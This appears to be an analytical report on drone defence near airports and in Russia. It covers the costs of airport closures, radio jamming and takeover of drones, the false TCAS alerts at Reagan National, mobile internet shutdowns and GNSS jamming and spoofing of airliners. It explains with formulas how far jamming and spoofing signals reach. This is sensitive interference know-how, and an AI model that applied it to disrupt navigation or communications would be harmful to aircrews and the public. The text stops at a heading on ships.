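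Closures have continued since. Luxembourg's only airport stopped flights for several hours on 18 September 2026, according to Meduza's *Luxembourg’s only airport halted flights for hours after ‘unauthorized drones’ were detected* (2026). Jersey had disruptions on two consecutive evenings at the end of October. On 27 November, Cologne Bonn closed for about two and a half hours after a single drone report, and 32 arriving flights, 17 of them cargo, were diverted, according to Airways Magazine's *Drone Sighting Halts Flights at Cologne Bonn Airport*.

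The best estimate of the total cost is for Germany. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) identified 116 relevant incidents at 25 airports among 226 drone reports from 2025, according to Silicon Saxony's *DLR* (2026). They estimated that the aviation industry lost at least €60 million, or up to €160 million including knock-on delays and cancellations that drones may have caused. That is €0.5 million to €1.4 million per incident. The estimate covers costs to airlines and airports, so passengers' lost time would be extra.

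### Russia's airport closures

Russia closes airports far more often, and a much larger share of its alarms are probably real. Ukraine launches drones at refineries around St Petersburg almost daily, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026), and attacks many other regions too. The Russian aviation regulator responds by closing airports near the drones' path, often for a few hours at a time. Novaya Gazeta Europe, a Russian newspaper in exile, counted 217 closures between January and mid-May 2025, more than in 2023 and 2024 combined.

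The worst disruption of that summer came on the weekend of 5 and 6 July 2025, when airlines cancelled nearly 500 flights and delayed about 1,900. Estimates in the Russian press put the airlines' losses at about 20 billion roubles, or some $250 million. That is more than $100,000 per affected flight, which seems too high because most of the flights were delayed rather than cancelled.

These closures protect passengers from Russia's own air defences as well as from the drones. In December 2024 those defences hit an Azerbaijani airliner near Grozny by mistake. A country that fires missiles near its airports has a much stronger reason to stop flights than one where someone has only reported a light in the sky.

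### Close, pause or keep flying

An airport that receives a report can close until the police are satisfied, stop flights for a short fixed time, or keep flying with precautions. The costs above give a rough idea of how dangerous a drone must be to justify closing. If a government values a life at €10 million, closing for an average German incident, at €0.5 million to €1.4 million, is worth the cost only if it prevents 0.05 to 0.14 expected deaths. For an airliner with 150 people on board, that means removing a one in 2,900 to one in 1,100 chance of a crash that kills everyone. If only a third of reports involve a real drone, each real drone must pose a crash risk of about one in 1,000 to one in 360.

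A hobbyist's quadcopter near the fence is very unlikely to be that dangerous. Airports receive hundreds of drone reports a year, but no airliner is known to have crashed after hitting a drone. In January 2025 a small DJI drone did punch a hole in the wing of a firefighting plane near Los Angeles, but the plane landed safely. An attack drone with a warhead, or an operator who deliberately steers into the approach path, could easily exceed the threshold.

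Full closure therefore makes most sense when the authorities have a specific warning of an attack, as in Helsinki, or when defenders may shoot. It also gives police time to search without aircraft overhead. But the disruption can leave individual flights short of reserve fuel, as Florian Linke of DLR points out. Closure also rewards anyone who wants to cause disruption, because a cheap drone or a convincing false report is enough to ground a hundred flights.

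A short stop costs much less. Brussels Airport closes for at least 30 minutes after each sighting, according to The Brussels Times' *Drones are causing significant economic disruption, says Brussels Airlines*. Paris Charles de Gaulle held arrivals for only about 17 minutes on 19 November 2026, according to Mark (2026), *Drone scare briefly disrupts Paris CDG arrivals. European airports face repeated incidents*. The argument for short stops is that a consumer drone has to land soon anyway, since even the Mavic 4 Pro flies for at most 51 minutes. But every new sighting restarts the wait, and once staff and police are all watching the sky, false reports can keep an airport shut for hours.

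Oslo's airport has stayed open during drone incidents. In October 2025 a crew reported drones while landing, and the airport had minor delays but diverted no flights, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Unidentified drones disrupt Oslo airport operations* (2025). In December someone flew a drone near the western runway. Controllers moved two arriving aircraft to another runway, and police found the operator and seized the drone, according to Bernama's *Drone Incident Temporarily Disrupts Air Traffic At Oslo Airport* (2025). This confirmed drone caused far less disruption than the unconfirmed ones. DLR found that big German hubs also tend to close individual runways, which most regional airports can't do because they have only one.

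A pilot on approach can't reliably see and avoid a one-kilogram drone, so there is a case for stopping flights when one is reported. An official who wrongly keeps the airport open may also be responsible for a disaster, while an unnecessary closure hurts airlines and passengers, and few people will blame the official for it. This probably leads to too many long closures. A better default would be to stop flights on the affected runway briefly and extend the stop only if a second kind of sensor confirms the drone.

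Detecting drones requires sensors, and McNabb (2026) reports in *Danish Investigation Finds No Proof Drones Caused Copenhagen Airport Shutdown* that many airports still rely on limited or isolated systems. Germany's federal government has budgeted €30 million for detecting and stopping drones at the airports its federal police protect, and those police have drawn up graded protection plans for each airport. The government expects to need several linked systems because no single one can reliably detect every kind of drone over a large area, according to its answer in Bundestag's *Entwicklung von Systemen zur systematischen Drohnendetektion* (2026). It also ran a trial programme on airport drone defence that was due to end in June 2026, and in August it opened a test centre with DLR at Cochstedt. The Danish armed forces are training staff to recognise drones and building a network of microphones,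 radio sensors and cameras.

Part of the solution is organisational and cheap. Belgium's federal police have had an anti-drone team since 2021, with about 30 certified officers, two detection antennas, four jammers and three net launchers. The Brussels Times' *Belgium has an anti-drone unit, but it was 'not contacted'* (2025) reports that nobody called the team during the Brussels closure.

Some stops have been short. Munich halted flights twice on the night of 18 October 2025, for about half an hour each time (AP, *Germany’s Munich Airport temporarily closed following drone reports, but nothing found*, 2025), and for about an hour on 30 May 2026 (DPA, *Munich Airport briefly halts flights after suspected drone sighting*, 2026). But Luxembourg and Cologne Bonn lost hours in the autumn of 2026, so there is little sign of general improvement. Equipment alone doesn't guarantee improvement. The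 German government says that its police have successfully run a counter-drone system at Frankfurt since early 2025, yet DLR counts an incident there in July 2025 among the largest that drones have caused in German air traffic.

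## Cutting the radio link: jammers, takeover and mobile network shutdowns

The simplest way to stop a drone is often to cut the radio link to its pilot. The defender doesn't have to hit a small moving object, and nothing falls on anyone unless the drone crashes. But a signal strong enough to reach the drone also reaches other receivers. In 2025 a counter-drone system in Washington caused false collision warnings in airliners, according to the American aviation regulator. Russia has gone further and regularly cuts off mobile internet across whole regions.

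### Why a jammer reaches other people

A jammer works when the drone receives enough noise from it to bury the pilot's signal. In open air both weaken with the square of the distance, so the ratio of noise to signal at a receiver is

J/S = (P_j / P_s) · (d_s / d_j)²

Here P_j is the jammer's power, P_s is the power of the receiver's intended transmitter, and d_j and d_s are the receiver's distances from each. The formula applies to every receiver on the channel, including the drone's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a jammer transmits at 10 watts on a channel where drone controllers and home routers transmit at 0.1 watts.

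| Receiver | Distance from its own transmitter | Distance from the jammer | Noise relative to signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target drone | 2 km | 1 km | 400 times stronger |
| Someone else's drone | 2 km | 10 km | 4 times stronger |
| An outdoor camera | 100 m | 1 km | Equal |
| A laptop | 5 m | 50 m | Equal |
| A laptop | 5 m | 1 km | 400 times weaker |

Many links fail when the noise is about as strong as the signal, and Wi-Fi slows down well before that. Bystanders are therefore most exposed when their devices are far from their own transmitters. A household a kilometre from the jammer would notice nothing, while a surveyor ten kilometres away could lose control of a drone. Jamming a drone twice as far away takes four times the power, which quadruples the area in which any given device fails.

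Consumer drones share the Wi-Fi bands with Bluetooth devices and some hospital patient monitors because anyone may use these bands without a licence.

Jammers also affect bands they aren't aimed at. A powerful amplifier produces weaker signals just outside its intended band and at multiples of its frequency. Some long-range drone links use frequencies around 900 MHz, not far below the 1,030 and 1,090 MHz that airliners use to detect one another. Even a jammer that emits nothing outside its band can overload a sensitive receiver nearby that is tuned to a neighbouring frequency.

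The direction of the signal is hard to control too. A directional antenna still leaks some power outside its main beam, in side lobes. Metal roofs, glass towers and the ground reflect the beam in unintended directions. A test on an open range will therefore underestimate the effect in a city.

### Limiting the spill

A filter between a jammer's amplifier and antenna removes most of the energy outside the intended band. It does not protect other users of that band, and it works only if the operator installs the right filter and stays on the frequencies it was built for.

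A directional antenna greatly reduces disruption outside the main beam. If the strongest side lobe carries 1% of the main beam's power, it disrupts a given device only out to a tenth of the main beam's range. For the surveyor's drone in the example, the distance at which noise equals signal shrinks from 20 km to 2 km outside the main beam. The main beam still continues past the target, though, and near an airport there may be an aircraft behind the target.

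Defenders can also jam at lower power from closer to the drone. If ten small jammers each cover a tenth of a site, each needs about a tenth of the power of a single jammer covering the whole site, and only the one nearest the drone has to transmit. This reduces the affected area by about 90%, but defenders need more equipment and have more places to guard.

Jamming in short bursts reduces the harm from running the system, F in the break-even condition. The radar at the quiet airport in the earlier example raised about 740 alarms a year. A jammer that ran for two minutes after each alarm would transmit for about 25 hours a year, compared with 8,760 if it ran continuously. Most Wi-Fi users would hardly notice, because their devices resend lost data. Even a short burst could affect safety equipment, because a cockpit warning system can give a false instruction after a few seconds of bad data.

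### Takeover

Takeover avoids much of jamming's interference with other radio users because the defender sends commands instead of noise. The equipment listens to the link, identifies the drone model from its signal format, and transmits commands in the same format, which the drone obeys. This affects other users of the band about as much as adding one more device to the channel. The defender can also land the drone away from crowds, and investigators can recover it intact.

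But a manufacturer can release an update that fixes the weakness takeover relies on, and a home-built drone with an unusual or encrypted link may have no known weakness. So takeover works best against careless owners of popular models and worst against people who have planned an attack. Success rates for all drones can therefore mislead a buyer, because the break-even condition depends on the share of *hostile* drones stopped. A system that lands nine in ten of all drones near an airport might stop hardly any hostile ones. Takeover is still a good choice against nuisance flights, because landing a harmless drone by mistake does little damage.

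### False collision warnings at Reagan National

On 29 January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. On 1 March, crews landing at the same airport began to receive warnings of another aircraft just above them.

The warnings came from TCAS, the collision-avoidance system in airliners. It sends radio queries to nearby aircraft and calculates their distance from how long the replies take. According to Wise (2025), in *Who Attacked Flights Near the White House?*, it alerts the crew when a collision could be 20 to 48 seconds away, and at 15 to 35 seconds it instructs them to climb or descend. Pilots must follow that instruction immediately, even if it contradicts a controller's.

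Longo, Ratto and colleagues (2026), in *Unknown Target*, reconstructed the morning from recordings of air traffic radio and data broadcast by the aircraft. Ten aircraft received alerts between about 6:10 and 9:10 a.m. Eight were instructed to descend, some while flying at only around 1,200 feet (370 metres), and two received only the milder alert. Three crews abandoned their landings. The phantom typically appeared to be about 370 metres away, but no pilot saw it and controllers had nothing on radar. One crew told controllers that "there was something diving straight onto us", according to FLYING's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* (2025).

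Senator Ted Cruz gave the first public explanation on 27 March, when he told a hearing that the Secret Service and the Navy had caused the alerts while testing counter-drone technology. He said that the equipment used a frequency similar to that of TCAS, and that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had warned against using it (Funk 2025, *Secret Service anti-drone test accidentally sent D.C. flights urgent cockpit alerts*).

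The fullest official account is a letter that two senior Democrats in the U.S. House of Representatives (2025), Rick Larsen and Bennie Thompson, sent to the secretaries of transportation and homeland security on 14 April. It draws on an FAA briefing to committee staff. Larsen and Thompson counted ten false instructions and three go-arounds among airline and Coast Guard aircraft in the first week of March. Longo's count of eight is probably compatible with theirs, because Wise reports a second batch of alerts five days after the first.

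The FAA had analysed the radio spectrum and traced the alerts to a counter-drone system that the Secret Service, which protects the president and vice-president, had switched on at a nearby Defense Department site. The FAA had approved the system for a particular frequency range, with filters to keep its signal out of neighbouring bands. By the FAA's account, the Secret Service accepted these conditions but did not keep to them. The Department of Homeland Security's own procedures also required the Secret Service to notify the FAA that it was switching the system on, but it did not.

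The Secret Service told FLYING that it "did not conduct any drone system testing" in the capital region on 1 March. A Navy official told Wise the Navy was not involved. The Secret Service's denial covers only testing, so it and the FAA's finding could both be true if the agency was responding to a possible drone, the other possibility raised in the letter. A government source told Wise that the Secret Service had been testing equipment at the Naval Observatory, the vice-president's residence. When Wise put this to the Secret Service, a spokesman did not repeat the denial and said the agency was reviewing the event to make sure its systems did not interfere with air traffic.

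Longo and colleagues' analysis supports that location. They estimated the transmitter's position from the direction and distance of the phantom in each alert. Their best estimate is about 890 metres from the centre of the restricted airspace around the Observatory. The method's typical error in simulations was 855 metres, so the estimate fits the Observatory well but isn't precise enough to identify a building.

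It is less clear how the equipment produced the alerts. Leakage from a badly filtered jammer seems an unlikely explanation on its own, because noise would tend to hide real aircraft rather than create a false one. In 106 of the 110 alert messages that the aircraft broadcast, the phantom was at the same altitude, 2,300 feet. Longo and colleagues conclude that a ground transmitter was probably sending signals that resembled replies from an older type of aircraft transponder. They suggest that a defensive system might do this deliberately to keep aircraft out of protected airspace. Ryan Gerdes, a security researcher at Virginia Tech, doubted that the source was counter-drone equipment, because drones don't usually carry TCAS.

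Longo and colleagues also say the event is consistent with a deliberate cyberattack, and that an attacker could have chosen the spot to cast suspicion on the American government. An attack looks very unlikely, because the FAA told Wise it had found the source and corrected it. When Longo and colleagues wrote their paper, neither the FAA nor the American accident investigators had published an explanation.

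No aircraft crashed, but a crew that obeys a false instruction has to manoeuvre abruptly close to the ground, and false alarms teach pilots to distrust true ones. Longo told Wise that one crew had ignored its instruction only a month after the fatal collision.

Existing rules would probably have prevented all of this if the Secret Service had followed them. Telling controllers matters almost as much as the filter, because a controller who knows that a counter-drone system is running can ask for it to be switched off after the first strange alert. The controllers were not told, and the alerts went on for three hours. Longo and colleagues calculate that their method could have narrowed the source's location to 4.3 square kilometres within the first 40 minutes. But that area would have had only a one in three chance of containing the transmitter, so a telephone call would have been much more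 useful.

### What the FAA has tested

Since 2018, US law has required the FAA to ensure that counter-drone systems used by federal agencies do not interfere with aviation. According to the FAA's *Airport Safety and Airspace Hazard Mitigation and Enforcement (Section 383)*, the agency chose to run trials at five airports in Atlantic City, Syracuse, Columbus (Rickenbacker), Huntsville and Seattle-Tacoma. It planned to test at least ten systems between February 2022 and September 2023. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *More Airports Test RF as Counter Measure for UAS in Restricted Airspace*, the trials included radio-frequency equipment for detecting, identifying and stopping drones, and the FAA planned to use Atlantic City as a baseline for measuring how terrain, interference and a nearby city affect performance.

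Defense Daily's *FAA Drone Detection And Mitigation Testing Shows Mixed Results* reports that only 33% of the technologies for stopping drones completed the FAA's testing programme, against 62% of the detection technologies. Completing the programme didn't mean passing it, since the FAA was still analysing how well the systems had performed, and dropping out doesn't prove that a system interfered with aircraft. But the figures suggest that buyers shouldn't assume a product on the market is ready for an airport.

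The FAA is still working out how much radio emission from counter-drone equipment is acceptable at airports. In May 2026 its researchers measured baseline emissions while training air marshals to use the equipment, partly for the football World Cup (FAA, *In the Spotlight*, 2026). In July they joined the Transportation Security Administration for tests near Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. FAA's *Risk Appetite and RF Threshold Associated with C-UAS in an Airport Environment* (2026) describes this work as bringing the agency closer to an emissions threshold. So sixteen months after the alerts at Reagan National, the FAA could approve individual systems under specific conditions but had no general emissions limit.

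### Russia's mobile internet shutdowns

A government can also deny drones a radio link by switching off the mobile network they use. Russian authorities have done this on a large scale since May 2025. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *Russia's internet shutdowns disrupt warnings about incoming drone attacks*, they say that Ukrainian drones use mobile networks for navigation or targeting. Drones can use networks this way, since Russia's own Geran drones have carried Ukrainian SIM cards. A shutdown emits no radio signal, so it can't affect an airliner, but it affects everyone in the area who depends on mobile data.

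The most widely quoted estimate of the cost is $11.9 billion for 2025, from Top10VPN's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025*. Top10VPN is a website that reviews VPNs (services that hide a user's location and traffic) and campaigns against shutdowns. The report starts with a calculator that estimates lost output from economic data. It then scales each regional outage by the region's share of GDP and adjusts partial outages for the share of the market they affect.

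The estimate includes $3.73 billion from a restriction unrelated to drones, which let only the first 16 kilobytes or so load from many foreign-hosted websites. That leaves at most about $8.2 billion, or roughly 0.3% of Russia's GDP, for drone defence, and some of that may come from blocks on social media. Eco-Business' *From Iran to Uganda, internet shutdowns batter economies* (2026) quotes 37,166 hours of disruption, more than four times the hours in a year. Top10VPN counts overlapping outages separately, so the total depends on how many places lost service as well as for how long. The 146 million people affected are nearly the whole population, and most of them lost service for only part of the year.

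Even so, at the value of €10 million per life used earlier for airport closures, $8.2 billion is worth spending only if it prevents roughly 700 deaths a year, or equivalent damage to refineries and factories.

It is easier to observe the everyday effects of mobile shutdowns than to estimate their cost. People have gone back to cash and paper maps, according to The Irish Times' *‘Nothing works’* (2026). In *Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown* (Pedler, 2026), a man in Vologda region called Albert says he changes the name of his Wi-Fi network to communicate with his mother. Amnezia, a VPN provider that tracks the outages, told Pedler that they can last a few hours or two to three days, and that wired connections usually keep working. Medical devices that send data through the mobile network are vulnerable too. For example, a glucose monitor that sends a child's readings to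 a parent through a foreign server would stop sending them whenever the child was away from Wi-Fi.

The most serious harm from shutdowns is that they block drone warnings. Many Russians learn of an approaching drone from Telegram channels or an emergency app, which need data. When drones hit the Kupol plant in Izhevsk in 2025, killing three people and injuring 35, no siren sounded and residents couldn't reach the warnings on Telegram, according to local media that Antoniuk cites. In Cheboksary in September 2026, some subscribers received no alerts while others got dozens of identical messages. Text messages don't need mobile data, but people in seven regions told the newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe that they almost never received them. The newspaper also estimated that at least 36 civilians died in the summer of 2026 in strikes for which the authorities did not sound sirens. Shutdowns didn't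 cause the failure to sound sirens, but they cut off the online warnings people would otherwise have relied on.

A mobile network shutdown can block warnings and leave people outdoors who would otherwise have been in a shelter, which makes each drone that gets through more harmful. Suppose a shutdown stops a share p of the drones and raises the average harm from each of the others from h to h′. Ignoring the shutdown's other harms, it reduces total harm only if (1 − p)·h′ is less than h. The margin is narrow if the shutdown stops only one drone in ten, because it then does net harm once the loss of warnings raises the average harm from each remaining drone by more than about 11%.

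### The whitelist

The government has responded to complaints with a "whitelist" of approved sites that stay available when mobile internet is off. The digital ministry published the first version in September 2025. The list covers popular sites, government services and essentials such as health care, public transport and finance, according to CNews' *Власти разрабатывают единые понятные правила, по которым сайты попадут в «белый список»* (2026). It includes the internet company Yandex, large marketplaces and the national instant payment system.

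Restrictions soon became normal on mobile networks in much of Russia. Aris (2026), in *Russia's mobile internet 'whitelist' mode has quietly become permanent*, reports measurements of about a billion sessions by the network-monitoring company Vigo. In July 2026 only 30.5% of mobile sessions in the Central Federal District, which surrounds Moscow, ran without restrictions. The share was about 49% in Moscow and its region, but about 12% in the border regions of Bryansk, Kursk and Belgorod. In Bryansk it had fallen by 70.6 percentage points in six months. Mobile data use across Russia fell by 22% in the first half of the year, and voice calls rose.

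Being on the list doesn't guarantee access. In late July, Sberbank, the country's largest bank, would not load on any of the four main operators' networks during restrictions, according to Aris. The emergency ministry's app is on the list, but Sarkis Darbinyan, a Russian lawyer, told Antoniuk that its notifications may fail because they pass through Google servers that are not listed. The operators also keep their own lists, where they can add partners and their own services, so what works depends on the customer's provider. Businesses complained that they could not tell how to qualify, and in October the digital ministry was drafting common rules.

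### Defence or censorship

It is hard for outsiders to tell whether shutdowns stop many drones. Darbinyan thinks that they reduce attacks to some extent, but points out that the number of attacks has risen since they began. The rise is weak evidence against shutdowns, because Ukraine would probably have launched more drones anyway. A better test would compare how often drones reach their targets with the network on and off, but the Russian military and the network operators hold the data. A stronger argument against a large effect is that long-range drones usually have other ways to navigate, so losing the mobile network may reduce their accuracy or cut off live video without bringing them down. Na Svyazi, a Russian digital rights group, says that the restrictions in Izhevsk did not push the drones off course.

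The geography of the restrictions favours the official explanation that they are a defence against drones, since they are heaviest in the regions closest to Ukraine, where drones are most common. InternetUA's *У Санкт-Петербурзі та Ленінградській області обмежили мобільний інтернет нібито через атаку дронів* (2026) reports that when mobile internet failed in and around St Petersburg on 10 July 2026, the governor of the surrounding region blamed the threat of drones. That was believable because Ukraine attacks the area almost daily. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, nonetheless considers the drone threat a pretext for tighter control of information.

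The conditions for joining the whitelist are the best evidence that the restrictions serve censorship. According to Aris, a site must generally keep its servers in Russia and block visitors who hide their address. Those rules help the state monitor users but do little to stop a drone. The security service, the FSB, has also objected that some approved companies' infrastructure hosts VPNs and banned content. That complaint is more ambiguous evidence, since a drone might also use a hidden route through an approved site. The timing also casts doubt on the official explanation that the restrictions are a defence against drones. Such a defence could be limited to alerts, yet 59 regions reported restrictions on 21 September 2026, and in much of central Russia most sessions are now restricted at any time.

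During the parliamentary election that month, the authorities in Moscow region restricted mobile service but did not sound sirens or send text warnings during a major attack, according to the Institute for the Study of War. A government mainly trying to protect people would have warned them and left mobile service on. Drones were most likely a real reason for the first shutdowns, and still are near the border, but the system has probably since become useful for other purposes.

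Some of the critics support the war, and the Irish Times lists pro-war reporters and regional governors among them. In the spring of 2026 Sergey Anokhin, who heads the mobile operator VimpelCom, proposed a narrower defence that would keep full access for subscribers whom an operator can confidently identify as people rather than drone software. The task would then be to identify the few suspicious SIM cards instead of approving websites one at a time. The ministry has kept to its list of approved services. On 12 November the digital minister, Maksut Shadaev, said that the list had passed 900 services and that the operators' equipment could not handle many more, according to Kommersant's *Шадаев заявил о близости предела для расширения «белого списка»* (2026).

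## Jamming and spoofing satellite navigation

Unlike a mobile network shutdown, which mostly harms people in the country that orders it, interference with satellite navigation crosses borders. A signal that throws a drone off its route can also reach airliners and ships far away. Between January and April 2025, transmitters in Russia affected nearly 123,000 flights over the Baltic region, according to *Infraction of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2025) from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation.

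### Why a weak transmitter reaches so far

Satellite signals are faint because they come from more than 20,000 km away. Engineers give received power in dBm, a scale on which 0 means a thousandth of a watt and each step of 10 is a factor of ten. A GPS signal arrives at about −128 dBm. A jammer that transmits 1 watt starts at 30 dBm, and in clear view its signal loses

L = 32.4 + 20·log₁₀(d) + 20·log₁₀(f)

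decibels over d kilometres at a frequency of f megahertz. At 10 km and the main GPS frequency of 1,575 MHz, L is about 116. The jammer's signal therefore arrives at about −86 dBm, which is 42 decibels above the GPS signal, or some 16,000 times stronger.

A satellite navigation receiver can work even when noise is stronger than the signal, because each satellite repeats a known code that the receiver searches for. Suppose the receiver fails once the noise is roughly 1,000 times stronger than the signal. A 1-watt jammer would then reach about 40 km, and because noise weakens with the square of the distance, a 100-watt jammer would reach 400 km. An airliner at 10,000 metres drops below the horizon at about 400 km, so more power would not extend the reach. In practice the jammer needs more than 100 watts to reach that far, because the airliner's antenna is on its roof and the fuselage blocks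 some of the noise from below.

Better antennas on drones increase the disruption that jamming causes to other users of satellite navigation. A jammer on a 30-metre mast can reach a drone flying at 100 metres from up to about 64 km away. Jamming an ordinary receiver at that distance takes less than 3 watts, which would disturb airliners only within the same 64 km. If the drone's antenna suppresses the jamming signal a hundredfold, the defender needs about 260 watts, and airliners with ordinary antennas then lose satellite navigation out to the horizon. The area in which airliners are affected grows about fortyfold, but the defender gains no extra coverage against drones.

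Measurements fit these figures. The six governments that supplied ICAO's evidence (Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Sweden) recorded interference between −120 and −80 dBm. A transmitter of a few hundred watts with a clear line of sight would produce the strongest of these readings from 100 km away.

American warning areas are even larger. Before one military jamming test in New Mexico in 2026, a public notice warned of interference within 240 nautical miles (444 km) for aircraft up to 10,000 feet above the ground, and within 366 nautical miles (678 km) at higher altitudes. These distances come from *GPS jamming active when King Air struck mountain*, published by AOPA, the American association of private pilots. An aircraft at 10,000 feet is in line of sight of a ground-level transmitter only out to about 230 km, so the notice probably includes a wide margin or allows for transmitters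 on high ground.

### Why spoofing is harder to notice

A spoofed receiver seems to work normally because the false signals copy the format of the real ones, and they need to be only somewhat stronger. A one-watt signal is still about nine times stronger than GPS after 400 km, so a spoofer can affect airliners out to the horizon with far less power than a jammer needs. But a receiver that is already tracking the real satellites may keep tracking them, so some transmitters jam and spoof together.

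Jamming makes the position disappear, which a crew usually notices at once, while spoofing can show a false position on a display that looks normal. No cockpit alert distinguishes between the two, according to *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin that EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, revised in July. EASA considers spoofing the greater safety risk because crews may take longer to detect it. A false position sometimes triggers no warning, according to *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) from IATA, the airlines' trade association. The crew then has to spot indirect clues, such as a clock that jumps or a ground speed that doesn't fit the airspeed.

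Spoofing can be easy to see from outside the aircraft, because aircraft broadcast the positions they compute. Between November 2024 and February 2025, a spoofer near Rostov in southern Russia affected 293 flights, which broadcast false positions on a circular path around the city. On 27 November 2024, an Air India flight from New Delhi to Amsterdam encountered false signals near both Rostov and Smolensk before it entered European airspace.

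### What happens in an airliner

A false position can make an aircraft turn without a command from the crew or leave the route controllers have cleared. The aircraft also broadcasts the false position, so controllers and nearby aircraft may see the same error on their screens.

The effects can also outlast the interference. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover. An airliner covers over 400 km in that time, so a flight jammed over the Baltic could still have no satellite position when it begins its approach to a German airport.

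According to EASA, a wrong clock also causes errors in the fuel computation and the flight management system, which stores and follows the route. The aircraft may also discard text messages from controllers, because each one is timestamped and can look out of date.

Spoofing can make an aircraft's terrain warning system falsely order the crew to "pull up", because the system compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground. These false warnings have occurred even during cruise, and some crews have responded by climbing steeply without telling controllers. Terrain warnings take priority over traffic alerts, so a false one could suppress a real warning about another aircraft. A system with the wrong position may also fail to warn of a real mountain.

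Many approach procedures rely on satellite navigation. If it fails, the crew can follow the radio beams of an instrument landing system, provided the airport has one. Otherwise they may have to divert. Finnair's approach procedures at Tartu in Estonia depended on satellites, so the airline suspended flights there for a month in the spring of 2024 after interference had made two of its aircraft turn back.

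Jamming and spoofing add to the work of controllers, who may have to give headings to several lost aircraft at once. EASA asks air traffic services to check regularly whether they can still handle the same number of flights at the same spacing.

EASA nevertheless does not class the situation as an "unsafe condition", which would allow it to issue binding orders, and the recommendations in its bulletin are voluntary. This approach is reasonable for an airliner with radar coverage and working ground beacons, but less so for an aircraft flying in mountains at night.

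### How often it happens

According to IATA (2026), reports of jamming rose by 67% between 2023 and 2025, and reports of spoofing rose by 193%. Some accounts misreport these figures. RTÉ's *Why planes are getting 'lost' due to GPS spoofing and jamming*, for example, gives 67% as the rise in incidents and 193% as the "overall increase".

The growth partly reflects what crews choose to report. EASA doesn't require airlines to report jamming that had no effect on safety, but it asks them to report every spoofing event. The flight data that IATA collects from more than 300 operators avoid this problem because they are recorded automatically. In those data, the rate of GPS losses rose by 43% between 2023 and 2025, but by only 2% in 2025. The data don't yet measure spoofing separately. BB.LV's *Latvia Reports Hundreds of GPS Interferences in the Sky* (2026) shows that Latvia's reports kept rising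 quickly in 2025.

| Year | GPS losses per 1,000 flights worldwide (IATA) | Interference cases in Latvian airspace (BB.LV) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 28.1 | – |
| 2022 | 30.9 | 26 |
| 2023 | 39.9 | 342 |
| 2024 | 56.1 | 820 |
| 2025 | 57.1 (provisional) | 1,276 |

In the first four months of 2026 Latvia recorded 379 cases, 5% fewer than a year earlier.

EASA counted about 6,000 spoofing events in 2024, a quarter of them during approach, according to Simon Innocent, a manager at the avionics maker Honeywell, in Aviation Week's *Spoofing*. Innocent added that real events are believed to be 50 times more frequent, which would mean about 300,000 a year. A workgroup's estimate of 41,000 spoofed flights in a single month, quoted in EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026), implies the same order of magnitude if that month was typical. The true share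 during approach is probably below a quarter, since crews close to the ground have more reason to file a report.

The ICAO figure for the Baltic region is the sum of four monthly counts, which rose from 23,438 flights in January 2025 to 41,282 in April. Interference affected 27.4% of flights in the six countries' airspace in April, up from about 7.5% in May 2024. In some areas, the April share was more than 42%. These shares are based on the position quality that aircraft broadcast, so they probably include many flights whose crews had little trouble.

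Interference was still widespread in late 2026. On 25 November, EASA (2026) listed 43 airspace regions with significant interference in the previous week. Ankara ranked first, the Emirates second, Warsaw 13th and Helsinki 17th. EASA ranks regions by the share of aircraft that broadcast poor position quality, so the list measures exposure to interference and is a poor measure of danger.

### Whether it has caused a crash

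Between August 2021 and December 2025, IATA's flight data recorded about 1.5 million losses of GPS in 30.7 million flights. If none of them led to a crash, the chance of a crash per loss is, with 95% confidence, below about one in 500,000. If each affected Baltic flight in April 2025 had one such loss, the added risk there could be as high as one crash in 1.8 million flights, although the true figure is probably far lower. That upper limit is close to the hypothetical one-in-a-million risk in the earlier airport example. Even 1.5 million losses are too few to show that interference meets the aviation standard of about one in a billion.

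The strongest evidence of a fatal effect comes from a military test rather than a drone defence. Shortly after midnight on 14 May 2026, an air ambulance carrying two pilots and two nurses was flying to Ruidoso, New Mexico, while the US military was jamming GPS from the White Sands Missile Range. The crew told controllers they had lost GPS and asked for a heading. The crews of three other aircraft also reported losing GPS, and one needed extra help to find a ground beacon.

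At 12:05 a supervisor asked the military to stop jamming, and two minutes later the aircraft's position broadcasts returned to normal. The crew then said they could see their destination, and the controller cleared them to fly there by eye. At 12:10 air traffic control told the military that it could resume jamming. The aircraft hit a mountain ridge at 12:15, killing all four people aboard, and the wildfire it started burned for nearly a month.

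Drawing on the preliminary accident report, the U.S. Department of the Interior's *GPS Interference Testing* (2026) says only that jamming "may have contributed" to the crew's loss of navigation. Other hazards were the moonless night and an outage of the airport's automated weather broadcast, which ruled out both instrument approaches. Funk (2026) reports in *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* that the pilots had received a warning of the jamming, but the notice gave the area only as coded coordinates and a radius. Jamming very likely led the crew to ask for headings and took them off their planned approach, but it is still unclear whether they would have hit the ridge anyway.

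Todd Humphreys, who runs a radionavigation laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks the plane that crashed in New Mexico probably encountered "cover jamming". The Army tests spoofing at White Sands and jams GPS around the edge of the range so that the false signals don't mislead civilian aircraft, according to the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026). The Army apparently judged that losing their GPS position was safer for pilots than receiving a false one.

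The loss of an Azerbaijani airliner in December 2024, which killed 38 people, is weaker evidence. RNTF's *Outstanding Podcast* (2026) uses it to illustrate an item on jamming and spoofing, but Russian air defences hit the aircraft, so the deaths can't be attributed to interference alone.

Some reported incidents are also doubtful. On 1 September 2025 the European Commission said suspected Russian jamming had affected the aircraft that took its president, Ursula von der Leyen, to Plovdiv in Bulgaria the day before, but Flightradar24 found that the aircraft had reported good GPS quality from take-off to landing.

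### Ships

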